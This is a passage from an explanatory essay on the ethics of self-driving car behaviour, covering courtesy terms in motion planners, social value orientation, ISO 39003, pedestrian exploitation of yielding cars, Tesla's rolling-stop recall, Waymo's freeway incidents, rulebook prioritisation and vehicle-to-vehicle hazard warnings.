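C_self is the car's ordinary cost, which covers its safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_human is the other driver's cost if the car carries out its plan and the driver responds as well as possible. C_baseline is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy.

Subtracting the baseline penalises the car only for inconvenience it causes. A driver stuck behind a lorry is badly inconvenienced whatever the car does, and a formula that counted all of that inconvenience could make the car needlessly cautious. The penalty never falls below zero, so the car gets no credit for leaving someone better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

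Suppose a car wants to change lanes near a human driver. Cutting in costs the car 2 and raises the human's cost by 6. Merging behind costs the car 5 and the human nothing extra. The totals are:

- cutting in: 2 + 6λ
- merging behind: 5

Merging behind carries the lower penalty when 6λ is greater than 3, so the car waits once λ exceeds 0.5. At that value, two units of a stranger's inconvenience count as much as one unit of the car's own penalty.

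Sun and colleagues simulated similar scenes on a road at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at the equivalent of about 31 kilometres an hour, a car with no courtesy term cut in closely and made the human brake. As λ rose, it left a larger gap, until the human could keep a steady speed. When both started at about 32 kilometres an hour, the courteous car slowed and merged behind the human instead. In another scene, the car had to turn left across an oncoming driver's path. Without the courtesy term, it turned at once and forced the driver to brake. With the term, it waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

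The researchers gave the simulated car the human driver's exact cost function, whereas a real car has to guess whether the driver beside it is in a hurry.

### Choosing the baseline

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines: the robot car is absent, the robot is there only to help the human, or the robot carries on as it was. In the merging and left-turn scenes, all three are equivalent because the human would have driven on undisturbed. They differ when a human is waiting to turn right and the robot is approaching from the left and going straight. The human could turn immediately if the robot were absent or there only to help, but would have to slow down if the robot carried on.

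Suppose, for example, that going first gives the robot a penalty of 1 and the human a penalty of 4, while yielding gives the robot a penalty of 3 and the human none.

| Baseline | Human's baseline cost | Courtesy penalty if the robot goes first | When the robot yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 | 4λ | When λ exceeds 0.5 |
| Robot fully helpful | 0 | 4λ | When λ exceeds 0.5 |
| Robot carries on | 4 | 0 | Never |

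In the simulations, too, the robot yielded under the "absent" and "helpful" baselines and went first under the "carries on" baseline. In the last case, even a very large weight on courtesy would make no difference, because the formula does not count the human's wait as an inconvenience.

The choice of baseline is therefore a moral one about what each driver is entitled to. Under the "absent" baseline, the robot is an intruder on the other driver's road. Under the "carries on" baseline, the robot has a right to keep its current speed, which favours whoever is already moving. Right of way would be a natural alternative, but it could support either driver in this scene. The robot would have priority if it were on a main road, but at an unmarked American junction where both arrive together, it would have to yield because it is on the left.

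The "helpful" baseline can require a robot car to do a lot for a human driver. In one simulation, an obstruction blocked the robot's lane, a human driver was approaching in the opposite lane, and a third car was following the robot. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the robot backed up to stop the third car from pulling out, and held it there until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on real roads. The robot was also courteous only to the human driver, because the formula left out the third car's interests.

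### Courtesy among human drivers

To find out whether people drive this way, Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes from video recordings of a Californian motorway. They used 100 of these to infer the drivers' cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, once with only ordinary considerations such as speed and comfort, and once with the courtesy term added. They then used each version to plan the other 53 lane changes. The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind.

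This is fair evidence that the term helps to predict driving, but weaker evidence that people are considerate, because a driver who fears being hit from behind will also leave a large gap. Sun and colleagues warn against simply copying the human weight into a car, since it describes how people drive, which may not be how anyone wants a machine to drive.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much people care about their own reward compared with somebody else's, and expresses the balance as an angle φ:

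utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

The earlier lane change illustrates the angle's effect. With costs written as negative rewards, cutting in gives the car −2 and the human −6, and merging behind gives the car −5 and the human 0.

| Orientation | Angle | Utility of cutting in | Utility of merging behind | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 2.8 | −3.5 | Cut in |
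| Egoistic | 0° | −2 | −5 | Cut in |
| Prosocial | 45° | −5.7 | −3.5 | Merge behind |
| Altruistic | 90° | −6 | 0 | Merge behind |

The choice changes at about 27 degrees, where the other person's reward counts half as much as one's own. That matches the courtesy weight of 0.5, but the methods differ because social value orientation has no baseline. A prosocial car therefore also gains from doing favours and considers problems it did not cause. A competitive driver gains from the other person's loss.

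The software estimates another driver's angle by predicting the trajectories that different angles would produce and comparing them with the driver's actual movements. It treats traffic as a game in which each driver chooses the best response to everyone else's plans. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded motorway merges, comparing it with a simple method that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the prediction error by 5 per cent, giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent. Most of the improvement came from allowing for different degrees of selfishness.

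Merging drivers scored as more competitive than drivers already in the lane. In one recording, the driver in the lane was egoistic after two seconds, became more prosocial and dropped back after five, and closed the gap again once the other car had merged. Psychologists use the measure for people's general preferences, but those don't change twice in a few seconds, so in traffic the angle probably reflects the situation as much as the person.

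An automated car can act differently when it predicts that another driver will be generous. In a simulated left turn across busy traffic, the car let two egoistic drivers pass and turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. Without such predictions, a cautious car might wait until the road is completely clear.

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable for the car itself. They also suggest that the car could become more competitive when merging, or that users could set its angle, for example by choosing an assertive driving profile. An angle of 90 degrees would be a poor choice because the car would give no weight to its passengers' interests, and two such cars could wait for each other indefinitely. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) likewise places the most socially favourable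 angle between complete selfishness and complete altruism.

### What road users expect of one another

A formula can trade one driver's convenience against another's, but it cannot settle how much consideration drivers owe each other. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom worked at Waymo, approach that question through people's expectations. They call good driving "Drivership" and distinguish three kinds of expectation:

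- Empirical expectations are beliefs about what drivers will do. People expect some drivers to speed.
- Normative expectations are beliefs about what drivers ought to do, such as keeping to a safe speed.
- Furtherance expectations are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the road system.

One example is a minor collision on a motorway. People may expect the other driver to flee, even though they think both drivers ought to pull over to the shoulder. But if the cars can still move, leaving the motorway before stopping might cause less congestion and make another crash less likely. If that became normal, people might come to think drivers ought to do it.

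Fraade-Blanar and colleagues base Drivership on normative expectations that society shares and a car can physically meet. The average car needs about 40 metres to stop from 97 kilometres an hour, so nobody can reasonably expect it to stop in 23 metres.

Drivership includes "safety-centric" behaviour, which has a clear bearing on injury, and "socially-aware" behaviour, which has no clear bearing on it. Driving must be safe to count as Drivership, but it need not be courteous. In a planner, this would make safety a hard constraint and courtesy a weighted cost. The rule is sensible, but like the Munich planner it needs a maximum acceptable risk. It also leaves open how long a car should wait for a stranger once the risk is below that maximum. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues expect the answer to depend partly on local custom, since a lane change that is rude in one region may be normal in another.

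### The kindness rules of ISO 39003

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), usually known as ISO 39003, provides ethical guidance for automated vehicles. Its recommendations go well beyond avoiding inconvenience. A car approaching a crossing with no traffic lights should slow a little even when nobody is there, to show reverence for what the crossing means. If two cars meet on a single-lane road, both should move partly onto the gravel, although it would be more efficient for one to move over completely. A car should try to do at least one kind act for other road users on each trip or at some other interval. It should yield to people who are behaving illegally, and pull aside when a tailgater honks at it to enter a junction dangerously.

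Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call the standard's principles laudable but say they "provide little guidance for practical application". They quote one rule as requiring respect and kindness on every ride. The published rule calls for defensive, cautious driving that "does not prioritize personal efficiency", though the surrounding text mentions acting in kindness. This wording is a little more practical, but it doesn't indicate how much efficiency a car should give up.

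Some of the rules are specific enough to program. Under one rule, a car that cannot reach its exit without making nearby drivers change speed or direction should miss the exit and take another route or turn round later. Read literally, this gives courtesy almost unlimited weight, since avoiding a slight inconvenience to one driver could send the passengers on a ten-minute detour. But another rule permits lane changes that cause "minimal" changes of speed, without defining "minimal".

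The recommendations can also conflict. A car that slows at an empty crossing makes the drivers behind it slow down, but under the standard, cars should not do this unnecessarily. In completing a courteous act, a car might also stop for a pedestrian who didn't want to cross. ISO recommends eight checks for such rules, including whether a rule would still be acceptable if everyone followed it, and whether the driver would accept it in the place of the people affected. These checks are useful to designers, but two teams could apply them honestly and still build very different cars.

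### The car behind, the queue and the empty car

Yielding to one person can endanger another. Suppose a car doing 50 kilometres an hour brakes at 7 metres per second squared to let someone out of a side road, and a driver is following one second behind. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they will hit the car. If the car slows at 2 metres per second squared instead, the driver can stop with room to spare. A car can therefore yield early and gently, but should not yield if it would have to brake hard.

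Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California. In 57 per cent of them, a human driver had hit the automated car from behind, often after it did something unexpected. A car that stops to be polite can surprise the driver behind as much as one that stops because of a fault. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a way to measure how unexpected a car's behaviour is, by comparing it with what other people would have predicted.

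Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, included the driver behind in the courtesy term by penalising a car whenever that driver drove below or above the speed limit. In their simulations, the more altruistic car disrupted that driver's plans less, and the driver also followed it more closely. They count the shorter gap as a gain in traffic efficiency, but at a given speed it also leaves less time to react, so even courtesy to the driver behind needs a safety limit.

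When several people are affected, the car needs a way to combine their interests. Suppose that, in the earlier lane change, waiting to merge behind also inconveniences each of ten drivers in the queue by 0.5. If the formula adds up all the inconvenience, the totals are 2 + 6λ for cutting in and 5 + 5λ for waiting, so the car waits only when λ exceeds 3. If each of the ten is inconvenienced by 0.6 or more, it never waits. But if the formula counts only the largest inconvenience to any one person, the car waits when λ exceeds about 0.55, almost the same threshold as when the queue was empty.

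Minimizing total inconvenience can treat one person very badly. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that has to wait 20 minutes to leave a small road because this is better for the traffic network as a whole. If letting it out would delay 300 drivers by five seconds each, the total delay would be 25 minutes, so a formula that minimized total delay would keep it waiting. ISO objects that this reduces people to parts of a network. Counting only the largest inconvenience has the opposite fault, since it would hold up any number of drivers to spare one person a wait slightly longer than theirs. A reasonable compromise is to let one vehicle out and then move on, as many human drivers do.

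*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five strategies for courtesy and found that courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy it calls egoism gave better mobility and fairness than altruism at the same level of courtesy, but worse safety. Both strategies worked better when all vehicles were equally courteous than when some were more courteous than others.

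Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could give cars a higher courtesy weight when they have no passengers. Robotaxis drive many miles empty, so this could affect many encounters. The case for it is strong when an empty car is returning to a depot. In the original lane change, suppose that 4 units of the car's 5-unit penalty for waiting were for its passengers' lost time. Without passengers, the penalty would be 1 for waiting and still at least 2 for cutting in, so the car would wait even with a courtesy weight of zero. Leaving absent passengers out of the calculation can therefore be enough, without raising the courtesy weight. But an empty robotaxi may have a customer waiting for it, whose time should count. The operator also loses money while the car waits, though that seems a weak reason to make another driver brake.

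### Experiments with people

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Schwarting and colleagues tested their planners with live drivers. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that such tests are often missing for planners designed to interact with people. One of the most influential planners was tested with eight participants, and one of the most thorough later tests had 24, each of whom met the car three times. Scarì and colleagues recommend measuring how safe drivers feel, how they judge the car's behaviour and how much effort the encounter takes, as well as whether the manoeuvre succeeds. They did this for merging in a driving simulator, using human drivers as the comparison, and found differences in drivers' experience that technical measures can miss.

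Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested courtesy more directly. Fifty drivers in New York each had 12 encounters with an automated car at virtual junctions with yield signs. The car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It then followed one of three policies: always yield, never yield, or respond to the driver's movements in a way learned from recordings of people driving with each other. Drivers found the responsive car less stressful and hesitated less around it than around the other two. By these measures, at least, responding to the driver was more considerate than always yielding.

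Broaddus and colleagues analysed the same encounters and published counts of who went first. Leaving out the one layout where priority was ambiguous, the counts add up as follows:

| Policy of the automated car | Human went first when the car had priority | Human went first when the human had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Respond to the driver | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
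| Never yield | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |

The car that never yielded took priority from people almost every time. The car that always yielded still went first in about a quarter of its encounters because some drivers waited for it anyway. Yielding is not much help if the other driver cannot tell that the car is yielding. When priority was ambiguous and the yielding car eventually went first, the drivers in Broaddus and colleagues' model accelerated early, then braked and waited, and finally accelerated again.

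### The exploitation objection

If a car always yields, other people may learn to take advantage of it. The usual argument compares the situation to the game of chicken, in which two people head towards each other and the one who gives way loses. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, apply it to a pedestrian who gains 1 by crossing and loses 1 by waiting. If a collision costs the pedestrian 1,000 and the car stops with probability p, crossing is the better choice when

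p − 1,000(1 − p) > −1

A pedestrian should cross in front of an approaching car when the probability that it will stop is above about 99.8 per cent. Pedestrians can seldom be that sure of a human driver. If they know that an automated car will always stop, they should always cross, and on a busy street the car might hardly move.

ISO accepts much of this argument. In its standard, it predicts that pedestrians will quickly learn that playing chicken with risk-averse cars is "a sure winner", especially in busy places. It also warns that a more aggressive road user can always beat one who seeks an advantage. It still recommends that the car yield to anyone about to take its place in traffic.

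One reply is that the game leaves out laws and social disapproval. If crossing illegally carried a fine worth 20 on the same scale, a pedestrian with no fear of being hit would do better to wait whenever the chance of a fine was above 10 per cent. Şahin and colleagues tested the effect of such pressures on 36 people who delivered pizzas in virtual reality and earned a small reward for crossing the road. The participants jaywalked more in front of automated cars, mainly because the risk was lower and not because the cars were automated. This supports the objection's account of how people respond to risk. But traffic rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of vehicle, which suggests that the problem is manageable.

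The evidence on whether drivers exploit automated cars is mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites research suggesting that they might, by merging abruptly in front of the cars, and another study that doubts this and attributes drivers' reactions to their trust in the technology rather than to the car's behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people took the car's priority 72 per cent of the time when it always yielded and 45 per cent when it responded to them. But the yielding car had slowed down in front of them, so some probably took this as an invitation to go first. The drivers also met each policy too few times to show whether they would become bolder over months of sharing the same streets.

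Automation may also weaken people's habit of returning favours. Shirado et al. (2025), in *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, had people play a game of chicken with and without automatic steering. A realistic setting encouraged players to take turns giving way, but automatic steering made them more self-centred. They were playing with other people rather than driverless cars, so the result bears only indirectly on exploitation. Still, it suggests that designers should consider whether a car's courtesy encourages courtesy in return.

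A car can also be hard to exploit without being dangerous. The responsive car in New York gave way in many encounters but was less predictable to anyone hoping to push in. Şahin and colleagues mention a proposal for cars that discourage pedestrians by intruding slightly on their personal space, without seriously risking a crash. This might keep traffic moving, but it would frighten people on purpose, including slow walkers who weren't trying to exploit the car. ISO's standard rules out aggressively edging towards pedestrians for much the same reason.

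Some people will not see pedestrians who cross more freely as exploiting the car. On a residential street, pedestrians no longer have to wait for a gap in traffic, and the passengers lose a few seconds. The objection to crossing freely is stronger on a main road, where a steady stream of people could hold up a full bus behind the car. A signal-controlled crossing would let pedestrians and vehicles take turns, so each car would not need a rule for how many people to let across before it moves.

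## Assertive driving and bending traffic rules

Assertive driving means readily taking the turn, gap or lane that the law allows. A self-driving car sometimes has to drive this way, because if it hesitates when it has priority at a junction, another driver may start to move just as it does. Assertive driving is legal, but a car tuned for quicker progress also has more reason to go slightly over a speed limit or a white line.

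Drivers break rules for safety, to keep traffic moving, or for their own convenience. A car might cross a solid line to avoid a child, to get round a broken-down van while a queue builds up behind, or to pass a slightly slow driver, which benefits only the car's own occupants. One way to identify the safety cases is to ask whether the car would still cross the line with no passenger to deliver and nobody behind it. Many real cases are mixed, such as overtaking a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line.

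### California's safety exception

*Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* is the California DMV's regulation for companies that want to run driverless cars commercially. It requires a manufacturer to certify that it has designed its system to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues welcome almost the same wording in an earlier version because traffic rules can conflict with safety and with one another.

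The exception is looser than it looks because it doesn't specify how large the gain in safety must be or whose safety counts. It could arguably cover a car that crossed a line to spare its occupants a small risk but put a cyclist in more danger by doing so. The certificate also concerns the system's design, so a company can sign it honestly and still have cars that break the law by mistake.

Since April 2026, California has had more ways to respond when self-driving cars break traffic rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a process for police to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

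### Tesla's rolling stops

Most cars that use Tesla's Full Self-Driving software need a human to supervise and so are not fully automated, but the software is the clearest example of a company letting customers choose how assertively their cars drive. An early version, Full Self-Driving Beta, had three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. In Assertive, the car kept a shorter gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert. InsideEVs reports that, in the descriptions of Average and Assertive, Tesla told drivers the car might roll through stop signs.

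NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, explains how the feature worked. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if:

- the driver's profile settings enabled the feature
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 miles an hour
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
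- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had a good enough view on the approach
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less

If any condition failed, the car made a full stop. Tesla released the feature to a small group of drivers in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued only if the view was clear, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports.

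Musk had a point about speed, since a car travelling at 5.6 miles an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops within half a metre once the brakes are on. But the feature relied on the software to notice everyone nearby. A full stop protects people the software has missed, because it gives the sensors longer to find them and shows pedestrians that the car is giving way. Tesla had intended the car to break the rule for convenience, yet rolling through saved the occupants only about 1.25 seconds, plus any pause at the line, compared with stopping from 5.6 miles an hour and regaining that speed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared.

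### The faster profiles

The recall removed the rolling stop, but Tesla could still offer faster and slower driving styles. A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Beta software, partly because they did not always follow speed limits and could go straight from a turn-only lane, as Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drove faster and changed lanes more often than the others. NHTSA said it was in touch with the company about the profile and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic law.

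According to a dispatch from that month, reprinted as Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the regulator had just opened a broader investigation into the software, covering 2.88 million Teslas. It followed 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some owners complained that the software had misread the signals, which suggests error more than haste.

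A year later, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and that it put the fleet concerned at about 1,000 vehicles. The allegation is unproven, but if it's right, Tesla can't blame a supervising driver, because the cars don't have one.

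### Whose ethics a profile carries

A driver who picks Assertive over Chill knows roughly how the car will behave, so the choice partly reflects the driver's own priorities. But Tesla played a larger part, because it decided whether the car could roll through stop signs, at what speed, and on which roads. Drivers could not choose a rolling stop at 10 miles an hour, or on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The recall also treated the feature as Tesla's responsibility. Tesla reported that 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect, including those of people who had never switched the feature on.

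So a profile reflects the priorities of both the company, which sets the range of options, and the user, who chooses among them. The pedestrian at the junction has no say in either decision. Much the same objection applies to the ethical knob for unavoidable crashes, but a driving profile affects every trip. A company can fairly let customers choose how briskly the car accelerates on an empty road, where they bear most of the consequences. It has a much weaker case for letting them choose how closely the car follows a motorcyclist. Blaming the driver for whatever Mad Max does would also let Tesla sell a faster driving style without answering for it, although legal responsibility does give drivers a reason to supervise the car carefully.

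### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's passengers don't supervise the driving, so the driving style is almost entirely the company's choice. For years people complained that its cars were too timid, and during 2025 Waymo made them more assertive, arguing that a hesitant car disrupts the traffic around it. That aim is reasonable, and a car can achieve much of it without breaking traffic rules. For example, it can come to a stop at a four-way stop and still take its turn promptly.

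In the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, most notably in Austin, Texas. American drivers must normally stop for such a bus because children may be crossing the road. Waymo changed its software, but the violations continued, and the company issued a recall in December 2025. A failure to handle the scene correctly is a more likely explanation than the new driving style, because even pushy human drivers generally stop for school buses and Waymo had nothing to gain from a policy of passing them.

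The next failures were on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which its cars "did not recognize" signs closing a ramp and drove into construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area incidents, says the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". Waymo suspended freeway trips on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It returned to freeways in late July and early August with software that it said was better at recognising such scenes.

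On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo car reached a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter writes that the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then moved back into line after an officer swerved into the gap. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, watched the video and thought the car was trying to speed past the patrol cars.

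California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped freeway trips in every state, which affected five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare compared with the miles its cars drive. But the company had already recalled its software once for the same kind of mistake, and road workers have little protection besides a line of cones.

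### Errors and priorities together

The construction-zone cases look like plain errors, because Waymo says the software did not recognise the closure signs. The traffic break is harder to classify. If the software mistook the patrol cars for slow traffic, that was an error, but the car then looked for a way past, as its designers presumably wanted it to do in slow traffic.

A small calculation shows how the two combine. Let p be the probability, as the software estimates it, that the cars ahead are holding traffic back on purpose. Give passing them in that case a cost of 100, and give waiting behind cars that are merely slow a cost of 5. Then:

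- passing has an expected cost of 100p
- waiting has an expected cost of 5(1 − p)

The car passes when p is below about 4.8 per cent. If the company makes the car more assertive by raising the cost of delay to 10, the threshold rises to about 9.1 per cent. At an estimate of 7 per cent, the original car waits and the assertive one passes. Both cars' estimates are equally wrong, but the assertive car ends up in front of a patrol car.

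Investigators could separate the two causes by staging the scene repeatedly with ordinary cars and with patrol cars, with the patrol cars' lights on and off. If the car always waited once it had recognised the police, better recognition would solve the problem. If it still edged forward, the company would need to change the car's priorities. Before it reopens the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That is the right place to start, but the department should also ask how the cars behave when they cannot confidently identify what they detect.

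### Rulebooks

A car that may break some rules in order to keep others needs a ranking of which matter more. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the seconds spent above 45 kilometres an hour by the greatest excess over that speed. A car that had to exceed the limit would then do so as briefly and by as little as possible.

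A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. The order is partial, so it may leave some pairs of rules unranked, and it may also rank two rules equally. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. For instance, a rule against collisions ranks above a rule against crossing a double line, so a car that can't stop in time crosses the line if the other side is clear.

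Censi and colleagues also consider a car that comes up behind a stopped vehicle:

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the vehicle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line to pass | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D: cross the line by a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

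The researchers ranked avoiding blockage highest and taking a short path lowest. If keeping clear of the stopped vehicle outranks keeping to the lane, the car chooses C and crosses the line. If keeping to the lane comes first, it chooses B. The researchers ran both versions on the planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe, and the planned paths differed in this way. If the rulebook leaves the two rules unranked, it excludes A and D but allows either B or C, so two manufacturers could both comply with it and build cars that behave differently.

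Censi and colleagues value this freedom because it lets a regulator leave open the details it doesn't care about. But B endangers anyone who opens a door or steps out from behind the stopped vehicle, while C could endanger oncoming traffic if the car has misjudged the gap. The position of the blockage rule matters even more. If the lane is too narrow for B, a car with the blockage rule at the top crosses the line, while a car that ranks lane keeping above it waits until the vehicle moves, however long the queue behind. California's safety exception doesn't cover crossing the line to keep traffic moving, unless waiting is itself dangerous. The car wouldn't need the exception if the traffic code already allows drivers to pass an obstruction.

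A strict ranking also means that no benefit under a lower rule, however large, can make up for even the smallest violation of a higher one. If the clearance rule requires 1.5 metres and a pass within the lane would leave 1.49, a car that ranks clearance first will cross a solid line to gain one centimetre. The method lets designers avoid this by giving rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum, but they must then choose the weights, as they would for an ordinary cost function.

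Rankings can also put the law ahead of people's safety. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the car had to hit at least one. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second rulebook leads to a harder crash, but it protects the company from liability and perhaps spares an innocent driver.

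In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, sorted into about a dozen priority groups. They thought national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate. A published rulebook would at least let people see in advance which rules a car may break and for what reasons.

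### Strict compliance or good human driving

The case for strict compliance rests partly on trust. People outside the car know the traffic rules but not how far a company lets its cars bend them, and a pedestrian who sees a stop sign is entitled to expect the car to stop. Scale also matters, because a company that programs 53,822 cars to roll through junctions has adopted a policy, not had one driver's lapse, and it profits from the time saved. Rules also protect people when the software is wrong. If the software misses a child in a school zone, the car will do less harm at the posted limit.

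The opposing argument is that legal driving is not always good driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues give the example of Henry Bliss, the first person known to have died in a car crash in the United States. A car struck him in New York in 1899 as he was helping a companion off a streetcar. The driver had broken no traffic law, because the city had no traffic code until 1903. Social norms still fill the gaps between the rules, and other drivers rely on them. A car that waits for an hour behind a parked van because of a painted line is obeying the law, but only someone who expects it to be unreasonable could predict that it would wait. On this view, a car should drive as a careful, competent person would, which is close to what Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call Drivership.

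It is hard to define a good human driver. The lane-keeping rules of UN Regulation 157 include two mathematical models of one. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a test of both models against recordings of real drivers, in which one generally responded to hazards later than people did and the other earlier. Copying what most drivers do doesn't solve the problem, because many of them speed. A company that says its cars drive like good humans can therefore choose the definition of a good driver that suits it.

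The two sides disagree mainly about rules that get in the way of traffic. Neither has much reason to defend the rolling stop, and both would rather a car cross a line than hit a child. The car should probably be allowed to pass the broken-down van, slowly and with a clear view, under a written exception from the authorities that applies to every company. Speeding is different because it makes any crash worse, including for people on foot, who gain nothing from it. A car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it will annoy the drivers behind and prompt some to overtake, which carries its own risk. But a company that thinks a street's limit is too low can ask the city to change it.

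## Sharing data

A self-driving car affects people through what it records as well as how it moves. "Data sharing" can mean that a car warns nearby vehicles of a hazard, that a company gives crash and test data to regulators, rivals or the public, or that a company gives footage of passengers and bystanders to the police or insurers. Different people gain and lose in each case, so it is consistent to want a company to share its hazard warnings freely and its street footage rarely.

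### Warning other cars

Suppose a child is standing between two parked vans, about to cross the road. Car A can see her, but car B, approaching from the opposite direction at 50 kilometres an hour, cannot because the vans block its view. If she steps out ten metres ahead of car B, it will hit her at about 26 kilometres an hour, as in the earlier example of a street lined with parked vehicles. But if car A sends a warning when car B is still 40 metres from her, car B can brake gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, and slow to 30 kilometres an hour by the time it is ten metres away. If she then steps out, it can stop in time by braking hard.

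Engineers call it cooperative perception when vehicles share what their sensors detect. In simpler systems, a car broadcasts only its own position and speed, which would not help here because the child has no transmitter. Car A has to recognise her, work out where she is on a map that both cars use, and send that position with the time. Car B then has to allow for the delay and assess how reliable the message is. If the message is 0.3 seconds old, car B is already four metres closer. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy of satellite positioning at about 4.8 metres, which is more than the width of a lane. A warning based on satellite positioning alone might not show whether the child was on the pavement or in the road, so the cars also need to match their sensor data to a detailed map.

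The child and the people in car B benefit most from the warning. Car A's company pays for the equipment and may be blamed if a false warning makes someone brake suddenly. The loss of privacy is small, since the message only has to indicate a pedestrian's location and needs no picture of her.

A company can therefore do well by receiving warnings and not sending any. Suppose a company gains 3 from a rival's warnings and loses 1 by sending its own. If two companies both send warnings, each gains 2. But each saves 1 by staying silent, so this is another prisoner's dilemma, in which two selfish companies would both stay silent and gain nothing. The largest company has the least to gain from an exchange. If it owns 90 of every 100 equipped cars, sharing means each of its cars can receive warnings from about 100 cars instead of 90, while each car of a rival that owns the other ten can receive them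 from about 100 instead of 10.

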